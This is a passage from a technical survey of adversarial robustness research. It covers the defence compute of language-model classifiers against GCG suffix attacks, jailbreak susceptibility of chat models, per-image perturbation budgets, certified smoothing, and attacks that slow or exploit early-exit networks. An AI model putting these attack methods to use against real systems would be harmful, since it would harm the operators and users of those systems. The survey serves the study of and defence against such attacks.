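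Debenedetti and colleagues found that synthetic data, the choice of loss and the number of parameters were the most useful factors for predicting a network's robustness. Better training methods can also improve robustness without more data. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) used both the images and the internal features of a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. They added a term to the training loss that encourages the classifier's features to resemble the diffusion model's. Clean and robust accuracy both improved in CIFAR-10 experiments with 1 million, 20 million and 50 million synthetic images. The classifier doesn't need the diffusion model after training, so predictions take no additional computation.

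### Defence compute in language models

Larger language models need fewer examples than smaller ones to learn to resist attacks, but they need more compute. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) showed this with text classifiers built from Pythia, a family of models all trained on the same text. The classifiers had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters and performed tasks such as detecting spam.

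The main attack was greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which adds ten tokens, or word fragments, to the end of a text. At each step, it uses gradients to find promising replacements for these tokens and keeps the best one. In each round of adversarial training, the researchers attacked 200 new examples, added them to a pool and trained the model on 1,000 examples, some clean and some from the pool. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%.

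Without adversarial training, the effect of model size depended on the task. The GCG attack fooled the smallest Pythia model on almost every film review but fooled the largest on fewer than 20%. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, used the same data to measure how the cost of defence grows with size. Canale publicly registered the method before examining the outcomes, which limits the scope for choosing an analysis that gives a desired result. The measure was the compute needed to bring GCG's success rate on spam down to 10%, including the compute for the attacks used in training. For eight Pythia models with up to 2.6 billion parameters, it grew as

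$$\text{defence compute}\propto N^{0.60},$$

with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. The number of training examples fell as N to the power −0.42. The two results fit together, because the compute per example grows roughly in proportion to N, which would give an exponent of 1 − 0.42 = 0.58.

A model ten times larger needed about four times the defence compute but only 38% as many examples. Pretraining compute, the compute used for the original training on general text, rises tenfold for the same increase in size. Defence compute therefore fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

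The CIFAR-10 table shows the same pattern for networks above the best size. Doubling the network cuts the number of images by almost half but raises compute by 10%. The language models may all have been above the best size too, since even the smallest could reach the 10% target. With a stricter target, the small models might have needed more compute than the large ones, or failed to reach it at all.

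The exponent may also be too low. Howe and colleagues gave the smallest model 60 rounds of training and the largest only five, and strengthened the attack gradually over those rounds. The small models therefore trained on weak attacks for many rounds, which probably inflated the amount of training they needed. Among the four smallest models, which all had the same number of rounds, the exponent was 0.25, but its interval ran from −0.37 to 0.87. The estimates for three other tasks ranged from 0.35 to 0.49. When the models trained only on random added tokens, none of them reached the target against GCG, so the amount of training needed depends on the training method as well as on size.

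A defender also has to consider how much compute the attacker has. Howe and colleagues found that if both sides double their compute, the attack success rate rises at every model size they studied. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and they suggest that defence could eventually require less compute than attack if the trend continues. Their larger models also coped better when the attacker inserted the tokens near the end of the text instead of at the very end, but no model reliably resisted tokens at the beginning.

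Being larger may do little to protect a model against attacks that need hardly any compute. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. The larger models were much harder to break with GCG, but almost as vulnerable as the smaller ones to JailBroken, which needs little compute.

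## Should every input get the same perturbation size?

Standard adversarial training uses the same perturbation limit ε for every training image, although some images are much closer to another class than others. Suppose images lie along a line and the true class changes from bird to deer at position 10. The training set contains birds at −20 and 7 and a deer at 12. With ε = 8, the allowed versions of the second bird run from −1 to 15, so training pushes the network to answer "bird" throughout that range, including for the real deer between 10 and 15. The allowed versions of the deer run from 4 to 20. The two ranges overlap, so no classifier can answer "bird" throughout the first and "deer" throughout the second. The bird at −20 could move almost 30 and still be a bird, but training protects it only up to 8. Separate limits of just under 30, 3 and 2, respectively, would keep each image's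 range on the correct side of the true boundary.

*Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, 2019) argues that this happens with real photographs and shows CIFAR-10 images that visibly change class at ε = 8/255 or more. Bartoldson and colleagues' test with human viewers also suggests that some changes of this size alter what a picture shows. But according to *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), Yang and colleagues (2020) found that the classes in benchmark image collections are separated. The conflict may therefore mostly involve images that could exist but aren't in those collections.

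Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, blame the training objective instead of the size of ε. Adversarial training compares the network's prediction for an altered input with the label of the original. They propose comparing it with the true label probabilities for the altered input. In a one-dimensional experiment with 60,000 examples and a perturbation limit of 1, the usual objective failed to recover the true probabilities, while theirs came close. Nobody knows these probabilities for photographs, so in practice they train with a substitute loss based on squared error.

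### Adjusting ε during training

Balaji and colleagues' method, IAAT, stores a separate limit εᵢ for each training image and updates it once per epoch:

1. Attack the image with PGD at εᵢ + γ. If the network still classifies it correctly, choose this larger limit.
2. Otherwise, attack it at εᵢ. If the network is correct, keep the current limit.
3. If both attacks succeed, choose εᵢ − γ.
4. Move εᵢ a tenth of the way towards the chosen value and train on an attack at the new εᵢ.

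In the CIFAR experiments, γ was 1.9/255, so a limit could change by at most 0.19/255 per epoch. If the network misclassifies the unaltered image, IAAT trains on that image without an attack. The search for εᵢ adds one or two PGD attacks per image in every epoch, so training takes considerably more computation.

Training starts with a warm-up of five or ten epochs at a fixed ε of 8/255. Without it, nearly every attack on the untrained network succeeds and the per-input limits εᵢ shrink too quickly. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with IAAT had 89.62% clean accuracy and 38.08% robust accuracy (under PGD-1000 at 8/255) without the warm-up, and 87.26% and 41.16% with it. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, which gave 83.20% and 42.36%, IAAT with the warm-up gained about four points of clean accuracy and lost about one point of robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, it gained 8.8 points and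 lost 2.8. The average εᵢ settled at around 11/255, above 8/255, so IAAT did not simply lower ε for every input.

The trade-off was much larger on ImageNet, where Balaji and colleagues compared IAAT with training at a fixed ε of 16/255. The table shows a ResNet-50's accuracy under PGD-1000 attacks that target a random wrong class, which is harder for the attacker than causing an error of any kind.

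| Training | Clean | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 12/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ε | 50.99% | 50.89% | 49.11% | 44.71% | 35.82% |
| IAAT | 62.71% | 61.52% | 54.63% | 39.90% | 22.72% |

### Average margin and accuracy at one ε

Which of these networks is more robust depends on the measure. An image's margin is the size of the smallest change that makes the network misclassify it, or zero if the network already does. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of images with a margin larger than ε, so the average margin equals the area under the curve of robust accuracy:

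$$\mathbb{E}[\text{margin}]=\int_0^\infty \text{robust accuracy}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon.$$

Suppose that one network's margins on four images are 9, 9, 9 and 0, in units of 1/255, and another's are 20, 7, 7 and 4. At ε = 8/255, the first network has higher robust accuracy (75% versus 25%), but the second has a higher average margin (9.5 versus 6.75). Robust accuracy at 8/255 doesn't reflect the extra protection of the second network's best image, or how close its two images with margins of 7 are to being protected.

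The ImageNet results show a similar reversal. If we join the table's values with straight lines and count any margin above 16/255 as 16/255, the average margin is about 7.5/255 for fixed-ε training and 8.0/255 for IAAT. However, the fixed-ε network's accuracy is 13 points higher at 16/255. If that gap continued to 20/255, the fixed-ε network would have the larger average, so the result depends on where the test stops.

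In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) explicitly aimed to increase the average margin. Their method searches for the shortest perturbation that causes an error and trains the network to reduce the loss at that point, which moves the boundary away from the image. To find the perturbation, it runs PGD and then searches along the resulting direction for the point where the prediction changes. It ignores margins above a threshold, d_max, and trains on misclassified images without perturbing them.

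Training at a fixed ε may fail to increase a small margin. Suppose an image has a margin of 3/255. Training at 8/255 can lower the loss at that distance but raise it at 2/255, so that the network misclassifies the image at a smaller perturbation than before. Ding and colleagues measured margins by Euclidean distance on 500 CIFAR-10 training images. After training at a fixed ε, 37.8% of them had margins below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after MMA training.

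The next table gives their CIFAR-10 results under a combination of direct and transferred PGD attacks. The average covers clean accuracy and robust accuracy at eight values of ε, from 4/255 to 32/255.

| Training | Clean | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 8/255 | 85.14% | 67.73% | 46.47% | 12.33% | 27.27% |
| PGD, ε = 16/255 | 68.86% | 57.99% | 46.09% | 22.73% | 28.28% |
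| MMA, d_max = 32/255 | 84.36% | 64.82% | 47.18% | 18.91% | 29.39% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 70.96% | 52.92% | 18.23% | 30.46% |

PGD training at 16/255 gave a higher average than training at 8/255, despite lower scores at 8/255 and below. A defence can therefore improve its average without choosing ε per image. Unlike PGD training at 16/255, MMA raised the average without losing 16 points of clean accuracy. TRADES, which uses a single ε, did better than MMA on both clean accuracy and the average.

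Stronger attacks weaken the case for MMA further. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (Fakorede, Atsague and Tian, 2024) tested a wide ResNet trained with MMA at 8/255. It had 57.12% robust accuracy under PGD-20 but 44.52% under AutoAttack, while ordinary adversarial training gave 56.12% and 51.92%. Ding and colleagues measured the average with PGD, so AutoAttack might reduce or remove MMA's advantage on that average too.

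### Stopping the attack early

Friendly adversarial training gets a similar effect without storing or searching for a limit for each image. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, keep a common ε but stop PGD τ steps after the network first misclassifies an image, with τ between 0 and 3. Suppose PGD can take up to ten steps, each a tenth of ε. If the network misclassifies an image after three steps, τ = 0 leaves that image with a change of at most 0.3ε, while an image the network never misclassifies gets all ten steps.

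Zhang and colleagues argue that a full attack can push images so deep into another class's region that the network can't fit them without misclassifying that class's own images. Stopping early also reduces the number of attack steps, though by less as the network becomes more robust. In their experiments, raising τ above about 2 continued to lower clean accuracy but hardly improved robust accuracy.

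On CIFAR-10, a wide ResNet trained this way at ε = 8/255 had 89.34% clean accuracy and 46.13% robust accuracy under PGD-20. Raising the training limit to 16/255 gave 87.00% clean and 49.86% robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues compared these results with the 87.30% clean and 45.80% robust accuracy published by Mądry and colleagues, and concluded that robustness need not reduce clean accuracy. The Mądry baseline is weak, since Fakorede and colleagues obtained 56.12% under PGD-20 with ordinary adversarial training of a similar network. When Zhang and colleagues stopped attacks early in TRADES at 8/255, clean accuracy rose by 1.7 points and robust accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

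### Hard examples, weights and overfitting

Instead of changing the attack, a trainer can change how much each image counts in the loss. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* introduced GAIRAT, which gives more weight to images near the boundary. The argument is that even large networks can't fit every attacked image, so training should concentrate on the images that do most to determine the boundary. GAIRAT counts the PGD steps, κ, that an image withstands out of K, and sets its weight to

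$$w=\frac{1+\tanh\big(\lambda+5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}.$$

With λ = 0 and K = 10, an image gets a weight of almost 1 if the network misclassifies it before the attack, 0.5 if it withstands five attack steps, and almost 0 if it withstands all ten. GAIRAT then rescales the weights in each batch. It uses equal weights early in training, when distance from the decision boundary is not yet very informative.

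A wide ResNet trained with GAIRAT on CIFAR-10 had 53.76% robust accuracy under PGD-20, seven points above a PGD-trained network. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) multiplied the GAIRAT network's scores by ten while computing the attack, and its robust accuracy fell to 43.89%. The same change weakened the attack on the PGD-trained network, whose lowest result remained 46.73%, almost three points above GAIRAT's.

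Hitaj and colleagues attribute the false result to gradient masking. Running PGD for 200 steps had not exposed it, probably because GAIRAT leaves the probabilities of the wrong classes too even, so the usual gradient pushes the image towards all of them at once. Multiplying the scores concentrates the attack on the highest-scoring wrong class. The finding is limited to networks trained only on CIFAR-10. Hitaj and colleagues note that a GAIRAT network trained with additional images had 59% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

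There is also evidence that emphasising difficult images makes robust overfitting worse. In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) ranked CIFAR-10 images by their average loss under attack throughout training. They trained ResNet-18s with PGD on the 10,000 easiest images, the 10,000 hardest or a random 10,000. The network trained on the easiest images did not overfit, while the one trained on random images did. Training on the hardest images failed with PGD but not with ordinary training.

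When Liu and colleagues trained a network on the whole dataset, it fitted the easy images first. Its loss on the hardest images fell mainly late in training, while robust accuracy on test images was declining. For a simplified linear model, they proved that the disadvantage of training on hard examples grows with the perturbation size ε. This result supports using a smaller ε for hard examples, and they found that instance-adaptive training assigns them one.

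Changing the influence of hard images also changed the result, which is stronger evidence than timing alone that they cause the overfitting. Liu and colleagues gave hard images less weight, the reverse of GAIRAT, in a fast training method that reuses earlier perturbations. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 44.48% to 46.15%. Replacing part of each label with a running average of the network's own predictions raised it to 51.17%. Some of the hardest images were ambiguous or had the wrong label, which would make them poor training examples at any ε. But adding harder images to the training set still helped if training stopped early, so discarding all hard images would waste useful data.

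### Setting ε with a formula

Fakorede and colleagues replace the search for each image's limit with a formula:

$$\varepsilon_i=\varepsilon\,e^{\alpha d_i}.$$

Here dᵢ is the probability that the network gives the correct class minus the highest probability it gives any other class, so it lies between −1 and 1. The CIFAR-10 experiments with ordinary adversarial training used α = 0.58. At this value, an image that the network confidently misclassifies gets a limit of about 4.5/255, one on the decision boundary gets 8/255, and one it confidently classifies correctly gets about 14.3/255. Training uses a limit of 4/255 for the first 80 epochs and the formula for the remaining 30.

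The table compares this method, MWPB, with ordinary adversarial training, GAIRAT and MAIL. MAIL is another method that gives more weight to easily misclassified images. All results are for a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 86.21% | 56.12% | 51.92% |
| GAIRAT | 85.41% | 60.76% | 42.29% |
| MAIL | 86.81% | 60.49% | 47.11% |
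| MWPB | 86.82% | 59.18% | 54.16% |

GAIRAT and MAIL have the best results under PGD-20 and the worst under AutoAttack. MWPB improved robust accuracy by 2.2 points under AutoAttack without lowering clean accuracy, and by 2.0 points on a ResNet-18. These gains are better evidence for varying ε than the PGD results for MMA or IAAT. But part of the gain may come from the 80 epochs at a smaller ε, which depart from the usual schedule.

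### Choosing the noise for each input in certified defences

A similar question arises in randomised smoothing, a defence that can guarantee its answer against every change up to a certain size. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class has probability p, no change with a Euclidean length below

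$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.999, R is about 1.5.

More noise allows a larger certified radius R but makes pictures harder to recognise. Even if 100,000 noisy copies of a picture all get the same answer, we can be 99.9% confident only that the probability p of that answer is at least 0.99993. This limits R to about 3.8σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. One might therefore use little noise near a class boundary and more noise far from it.

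Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, showed that varying the noise level σ from input to input generally invalidates the guarantee of randomized smoothing. The proof of that guarantee compares the votes for an input and its altered version under the same noise. If the alteration also changes σ, the votes for the original may provide almost no information about the votes for the altered version.

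High-dimensional Gaussian noise nearly always has about the same length, σ√N for N input values. For a CIFAR-10 picture, N is 3,072, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 27.7, give or take 0.35. With σ = 0.45, the length is about 24.9. The two sets of noisy pictures hardly overlap, so a classifier could answer "cat" on one set and "dog" on the other.

Suppose the original input uses σ₀ and the altered one uses a smaller σ₁. Súkeník and colleagues proved that this method of proof gives no guarantee, however small the alteration, if

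$$\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}<\sqrt{1-2\sqrt{\frac{-\ln(1-p)}{N}}}.$$

Their slightly sharper calculation puts the minimum ratio at 0.953 for CIFAR-10 and 0.994 for ImageNet when p = 0.999. A guaranteed radius of 1 around a CIFAR-10 picture therefore allows σ to fall by at most 4.7% anywhere within that radius, and in practice by less. *SmoothMix* (2021) reaches the same conclusion by a separate argument. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) warns that some input-dependent methods still have this flaw.

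One remedy is to let σ vary slowly and check how much it could change around each input. Súkeník and colleagues built such a defence, but under this restriction σ could adapt only a little, and they concluded that the design needed improvement.

*Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2020) instead stores every input it has certified, with its region and answer, and prevents regions with different answers from overlapping. The experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet never produced such an overlap, but the guarantee requires the check. The check also makes each answer depend on earlier inputs and prevents the system from processing inputs in parallel. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023) avoids storing past inputs by combining several classifiers, each with a fixed noise level and the option to abstain.

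Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the noise level σ may differ between inputs if it stays constant within each certified region. They use one smoothed network to choose σ from a fixed set and a second to classify the input with that noise. The first network's guarantee gives a radius within which the choice of σ can't change, and the second gives a radius within which the class can't change at that σ. The final radius is the smaller of the two. The chance that the combined guarantee fails is at most the sum of the chances that each network's guarantee fails.

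On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues achieved higher certified accuracy (the share of images with a correct and guaranteed answer) than earlier input-dependent methods. The relative gains were 15.6% at a radius of 0.5, 20.0% at 0.75 and 15.7% at 1.0. Predictions took about 60% more computation than with standard smoothing. *AdaptDel* (2025) extends input-dependent smoothing to sequences such as text by deleting random elements at a rate that depends on the input.

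Sun and colleagues' radii are Euclidean distances, so they aren't comparable with the ℓ∞ ε values used in adversarial training. Changing every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a Euclidean change of about 1.74, so a guarantee with a radius of 1 doesn't cover all the changes allowed in the usual ℓ∞ test.

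## Can a robust network adjust its computation in use?

Choosing ε separately for each image changes how a network trains, but the trained network still does the same amount of computation for every image. A multi-exit network can do less computation on easy images by stopping at an early output layer, called an exit, when its prediction there is confident enough.

A common measure of confidence is the entropy of the predicted probabilities,

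$$H(p)=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c.$$

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and, with ten classes, 2.30 when all are equally likely. The network stops at an exit if the entropy is below that exit's threshold. Hu and colleagues set the thresholds for one CIFAR-10 network at 0.32 for the first exit and 1.35 for the sixth. If the other nine classes share the remaining probability equally, the leading class must have a probability of about 95% for the network to stop at the first exit, but only about 67% at the sixth.

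Stricter thresholds usually improve accuracy but save less computation. Adding exits gives the network more chances to stop early, but Laskaridis, Kouris and Lane (2021) point out in *Adaptive Inference through Early-Exit Networks* that computing an exit's prediction is wasted work if the network doesn't stop there. In Hu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, the exits added less than 2% to the full network's FLOPs.

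### Attacks on one exit or on all of them

An attacker who fools one exit gains nothing if the image leaves at another. Hu and colleagues therefore defined three kinds of attack on a network with N exits:

- A single attack raises the loss at one chosen exit.
- An average attack raises the mean loss over all exits.
- A max-average attack runs N single attacks, one for each exit, and keeps the altered image that gives the highest mean loss.

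They added six early exits to a ResNet-38 and trained it against different attacks, using PGD-10 at ε = 8/255. The training loss was a weighted sum over the exits, with a clean term and an attacked term for each exit. They then tested each network with nine PGD-20 attacks: seven single attacks, the average attack and the max-average attack. The table gives the lowest of the nine scores as robust accuracy, and computation in millions of FLOPs per prediction.

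| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | FLOPs | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One exit, adversarial training | 83.62% | 42.29% | 79.42 | none |
| Seven exits, ordinary training | 92.43% | 0.01% | 29.41 | 63.0% |
| Seven exits, attacks on the last exit | 83.74% | 5.58% | 48.27 | 39.2% |
| Seven exits, average attack | 82.42% | 40.53% | 56.90 | 28.4% |
| Seven exits, max-average attack | 83.79% | 43.32% | 57.81 | 27.2% |

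Training against attacks on the last exit protected that exit but left the second one almost defenceless. With max-average training, the ResNet was slightly better than the ordinary robust network in both kinds of accuracy and used 27% less computation. MobileNet-v2 saved 30% with this training, and only the network for handwritten digits exceeded the paper's headline figure of "over 30%". Robustness reduced the benefit of early exits, since the same ResNet saved 63% with ordinary training. Hu and colleagues suggest that a stronger defence makes images pass through more layers before the network's confidence is high enough to stop.

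The one-point gain in robust accuracy is weak evidence. The test predates AutoAttack, and an attacker who tried all nine attacks on each image could push the score below 43.32%. Max-average training also needs up to seven PGD attacks per training image, although attacks on early exits run through only part of the network. A fixed compressed network can do nearly as well. ATMC, Gui and colleagues' pruning and quantisation method, gave the same ResNet 83.81% clean and 43.02% robust accuracy at 56.82 million FLOPs.

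### Keeping an attack from spreading between exits

Exits share most of their layers, so an image altered to fool one often fools others. *NEO-KD* (2023) tries to make this less common with distillation inside a single network. For each attacked image, it gives every exit two targets in addition to the correct label. One is the average of the exit's and its immediate neighbours' predictions for the clean image. The other is the exit's own prediction for the clean image with most of the wrong classes removed, and each exit keeps different wrong classes.

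Suppose a network has three exits and four classes, and the correct answer is "cat". The first exit's target might keep only "cat" and "dog", the second "cat" and "deer", and the third "cat" and "frog". A change that pushes the first exit towards "dog" should then have less effect on the other two. The method reassigns the wrong classes among the exits at every epoch so that no exit becomes biased towards any of them.

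On CIFAR-100, attacks targeting a single exit fooled the other exits 20.12% of the time with NEO-KD, compared with 23.68% after max-average training alone. Distilling the last exit's predictions into all the others, a common way to improve multi-exit networks, raised the figure to 33.36%. But NEO-KD also reduced the average success rate at the targeted exit from about 77% to 61%, a larger proportional drop than at the other exits. Most of the improvement may therefore come from making each exit more robust rather than making the exits less similar.

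Either way, NEO-KD made the network more robust for the same amount of computation. Under the average attack on CIFAR-10, it raised mean robust accuracy over three exits from 40.04% to 44.20%. Using only the neighbours' targets gave 40.97%, and only separating the wrong classes gave 39.01%, so most of the gain came from combining the two. NEO-KD reached 41.21% robust accuracy with 10.59 million FLOPs per prediction instead of 20.46 million.

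The AutoAttack results are hard to trust. On CIFAR-100, NEO-KD had 22.82% robust accuracy under PGD-100 but 39.35% under AutoAttack, although AutoAttack should normally give the lower score. The paper reports that AutoAttack was weaker than PGD when attacking all exits at once. A fair test would need a version of AutoAttack adapted to multi-exit networks.

### Attacking the saving instead of the answer

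An attacker may want to slow a network down rather than cause errors. In *A Panda?*, Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020) showed that small changes to an image can keep a multi-exit network from stopping early. Their attack, DeepSloth, uses PGD to push the prediction at every early exit towards equal probabilities for all classes, so that no exit is confident enough for the network to stop there. Ordinary attacks rarely have this effect because they tend to make early exits confidently wrong, and the network then stops as early as it would have anyway.

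A score called efficacy measures how much a network uses its early exits. It is close to 1 if most images stop very early and 0 if none do. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03, slightly less than 8/255, the DeepSloth attack cut efficacy from 0.77 to 0.01 for a VGG-16 and from 0.89 to 0.06 for MSDNet, a network designed for early exits. The VGG-16's accuracy also fell from 88% to 13%. A variant of the attack that favoured the correct class avoided most of this loss, leaving accuracy at 81% and efficacy at 0.02, so a user might notice nothing while the operator ran the full network.

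An attack can increase delay by much more than it increases computation. Hong and colleagues considered a small device that runs MSDNet's layers up to the first exit and sends an image to a server only if its prediction there has low confidence. On CIFAR-10, the device normally sent 5% of images, and the average delay was 0.5 milliseconds. Under attack, it sent 96%, and the average delay rose to about 11 milliseconds.

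The attack is weaker when the attacker has no access to the network. Images altered using a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100 lowered the CIFAR-10 network's efficacy only from 0.77 to 0.63. Making a new perturbation for every image also takes the attacker more arithmetic than it adds for the victim. Reusing a single perturbation avoids that per-image computation but lowered efficacy by only 0.02 to 0.15.

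Adversarial training helped, but at a price. Hong and colleagues trained VGG-16 networks against several attacks, with these results on CIFAR-10:

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under average PGD-20 | Efficacy, clean | Efficacy under DeepSloth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 10% | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| PGD-10, average | 72% | 35% | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| PGD-10, max-average | 72% | 30% | 0.57 | 0.32 |
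| DeepSloth | 72% | 14% | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| DeepSloth and PGD-10 | 73% | 23% | 0.61 | 0.33 |

Training against PGD preserved some of the computational saving under attack but reduced it on clean images. Training on DeepSloth images preserved more of the saving in both cases, but the network lost most of its resistance to attacks that cause wrong answers. Combining the two kinds of training did not combine their advantages. Hong and colleagues suggest a defence outside the network, such as flagging users whose images continue past the early exits unusually often.

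The damage is limited because an image can't use more computation than the full network and its exits require. An operator can tolerate the attack if it has enough hardware to run every image to the end, but not if it relies on the average saving. The problem extends beyond image classifiers with a confidence threshold. According to *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), an attack called SAME adapts DeepSloth to language models, including models that stop once several successive exits agree, and is also designed to prevent that agreement.

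Early exits can also leak private information, since the response time reveals where an input left the network. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing the Exit*, studied a dishonest cloud provider that supplies the network but can't see users' images or the answers. The provider trains the network to be unsure about images with a chosen property, such as the subject's ethnicity, until one particular exit, where it becomes confident. The provider can then flag these images by timing the responses. On average across ten properties, it flagged 71% of the images with the property, and 79% of the images it flagged had the property. The network's accuracy at its official task fell by less than 1.3%, so users would have little reason to suspect anything. This attack requires control of the training, while DeepSloth only requires altering the input.

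### Letting the user set the balance

Some networks let the user choose between clean and robust accuracy after training. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Once-for-All Adversarial Training*, started from a common form of the adversarial training loss,

$$(1-\lambda)L_{\text{clean}}+\lambda L_{\text{attacked}}.$$

Normally, the trainer fixes λ in advance and has to train a new network to change it. Wang and colleagues' method, OAT, makes λ an input to the network. During training, it draws a random λ for each image, uses it in the loss and feeds it to the network. Small additional networks turn λ into a multiplier and an offset for each channel (the output of one filter), so the same weights can behave differently at each setting of λ.

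This did not work well at first because of batch normalisation, which rescales each channel using its mean and variance over the training data. Clean and attacked images have different statistics, so a single set suits only one of them. On SVHN, the network with shared statistics stayed near 62% robust accuracy at every λ from 0.1 to 1, and its clean accuracy stayed below 94%. OAT therefore keeps two sets of statistics, one for λ = 0 and one for all other values. A single network could then move from 94.43% clean accuracy and 62.16% robust accuracy under PGD-7 to 97.07% and 37.32%. It also worked at values of λ not seen in training.

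An extension called OATS also lets the user set the network's width to all, three-quarters or half of its channels. Each width has its own two sets of statistics. Halving the width cuts the arithmetic to roughly a quarter. At three-quarters width on CIFAR-10, OATS's most robust setting had 1.34 points higher robust accuracy than a network with adjustable width but a fixed λ. Wang and colleagues left out quarter width because its robust accuracy was too low to be useful, which fits the earlier evidence that robust networks need capacity.

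OAT's additional networks take up memory. In 2023, Kundu, Sundaresan and colleagues, in *FLOAT*, replaced them with noise added to the weights:

$$\hat\theta_l=\theta_l+\lambda\,\alpha_l\,\eta_l.$$

Here θ_l denotes the weights of layer l, η_l is random noise with the same spread as those weights, and α_l is a noise strength that the network learns for each layer. Training uses only λ = 0 for clean images and λ = 1 for attacked ones, again with separate statistics. In use, scaling the noise down gives settings between these two. FLOAT trained up to 1.43 times as fast as OAT. Kundu and colleagues found that OAT's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 could vary by up to 22 points depending on the values of λ used in training, although Wang and colleagues had seen little difference between two sets of values on SVHN.

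A follow-up by Kundu, Sundaresan and colleagues (2023), *Sparse Mixture Once-for-All Adversarial Training*, introduced SMART, which uses different but overlapping halves of the later layers' weights for clean and attacked images. The table compares the methods for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 under PGD, with parameter counts relative to a standard network.

| Method | Clean, λ = 0 | Robust, λ = 0 | Clean, λ = 1 | Robust, λ = 1 | Parameters |
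|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each λ | 94.81% | 0.84% | 87.43% | 55.72% | 2 or more |
| OAT | 92.82% | 21.72% | 88.15% | 53.67% | 1.47 |
| FLOAT | 95.22% | 21.97% | 89.01% | 56.31% | 1.00 |
| SMART | 95.26% | 19.36% | 89.04% | 57.84% | 0.54 |

FLOAT and SMART did at least as well as separate networks at both settings. At λ = 0, all three adjustable networks kept some robustness, probably because they share weights with the robust setting. Noise in the weights could weaken a gradient-based attack, so PGD alone is not a convincing test. Kundu and colleagues checked for gradient masking and ran the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised defences. FLOAT still outperformed the separately trained networks.

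None of these networks can detect whether someone has altered an image, so the user has to choose λ beforehand, for example by making a vehicle more cautious in an unfamiliar place. An attacker can wait until the setting favours clean accuracy.

### Spending more computation on each image

If slower predictions are acceptable, the extra computation might improve robustness. Adaptive test-time defences run an optimisation for every input, either to remove the perturbation from the image or to adjust the network. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) retested nine of these defences on CIFAR-10 in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. Each row of the table shows one defence, and the rows are ordered by prediction time relative to the same network without the defence. The last column gives that network's robust accuracy without the defence.

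| Prediction time | Published robust accuracy | Retested | Network alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| 4 times | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| 8 times | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| 40 times | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| 46 times | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| 59 times (ε = 2/255) | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| 176 times | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| 407 times | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
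| 518 times | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

None of the defences improved a network that was already robust, and four made such a network worse. The defence with the largest gain, from 0% to 33.7%, took 176 times as long per prediction and still left the network less robust than ordinary adversarial training would.

A standard attack can overstate robustness, as it did for the fastest defence. Its developers ran AutoAttack on the network alone and then tested the defended version on the resulting images. AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, and it often failed because the network was already robust, so most of the test images were unaltered. On a sample of 1,000 images, this procedure gave 60.9% robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues instead altered every image to maximise the loss, whether or not the change fooled the network alone, and robust accuracy fell to 52.2%.

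### Reasoning for longer

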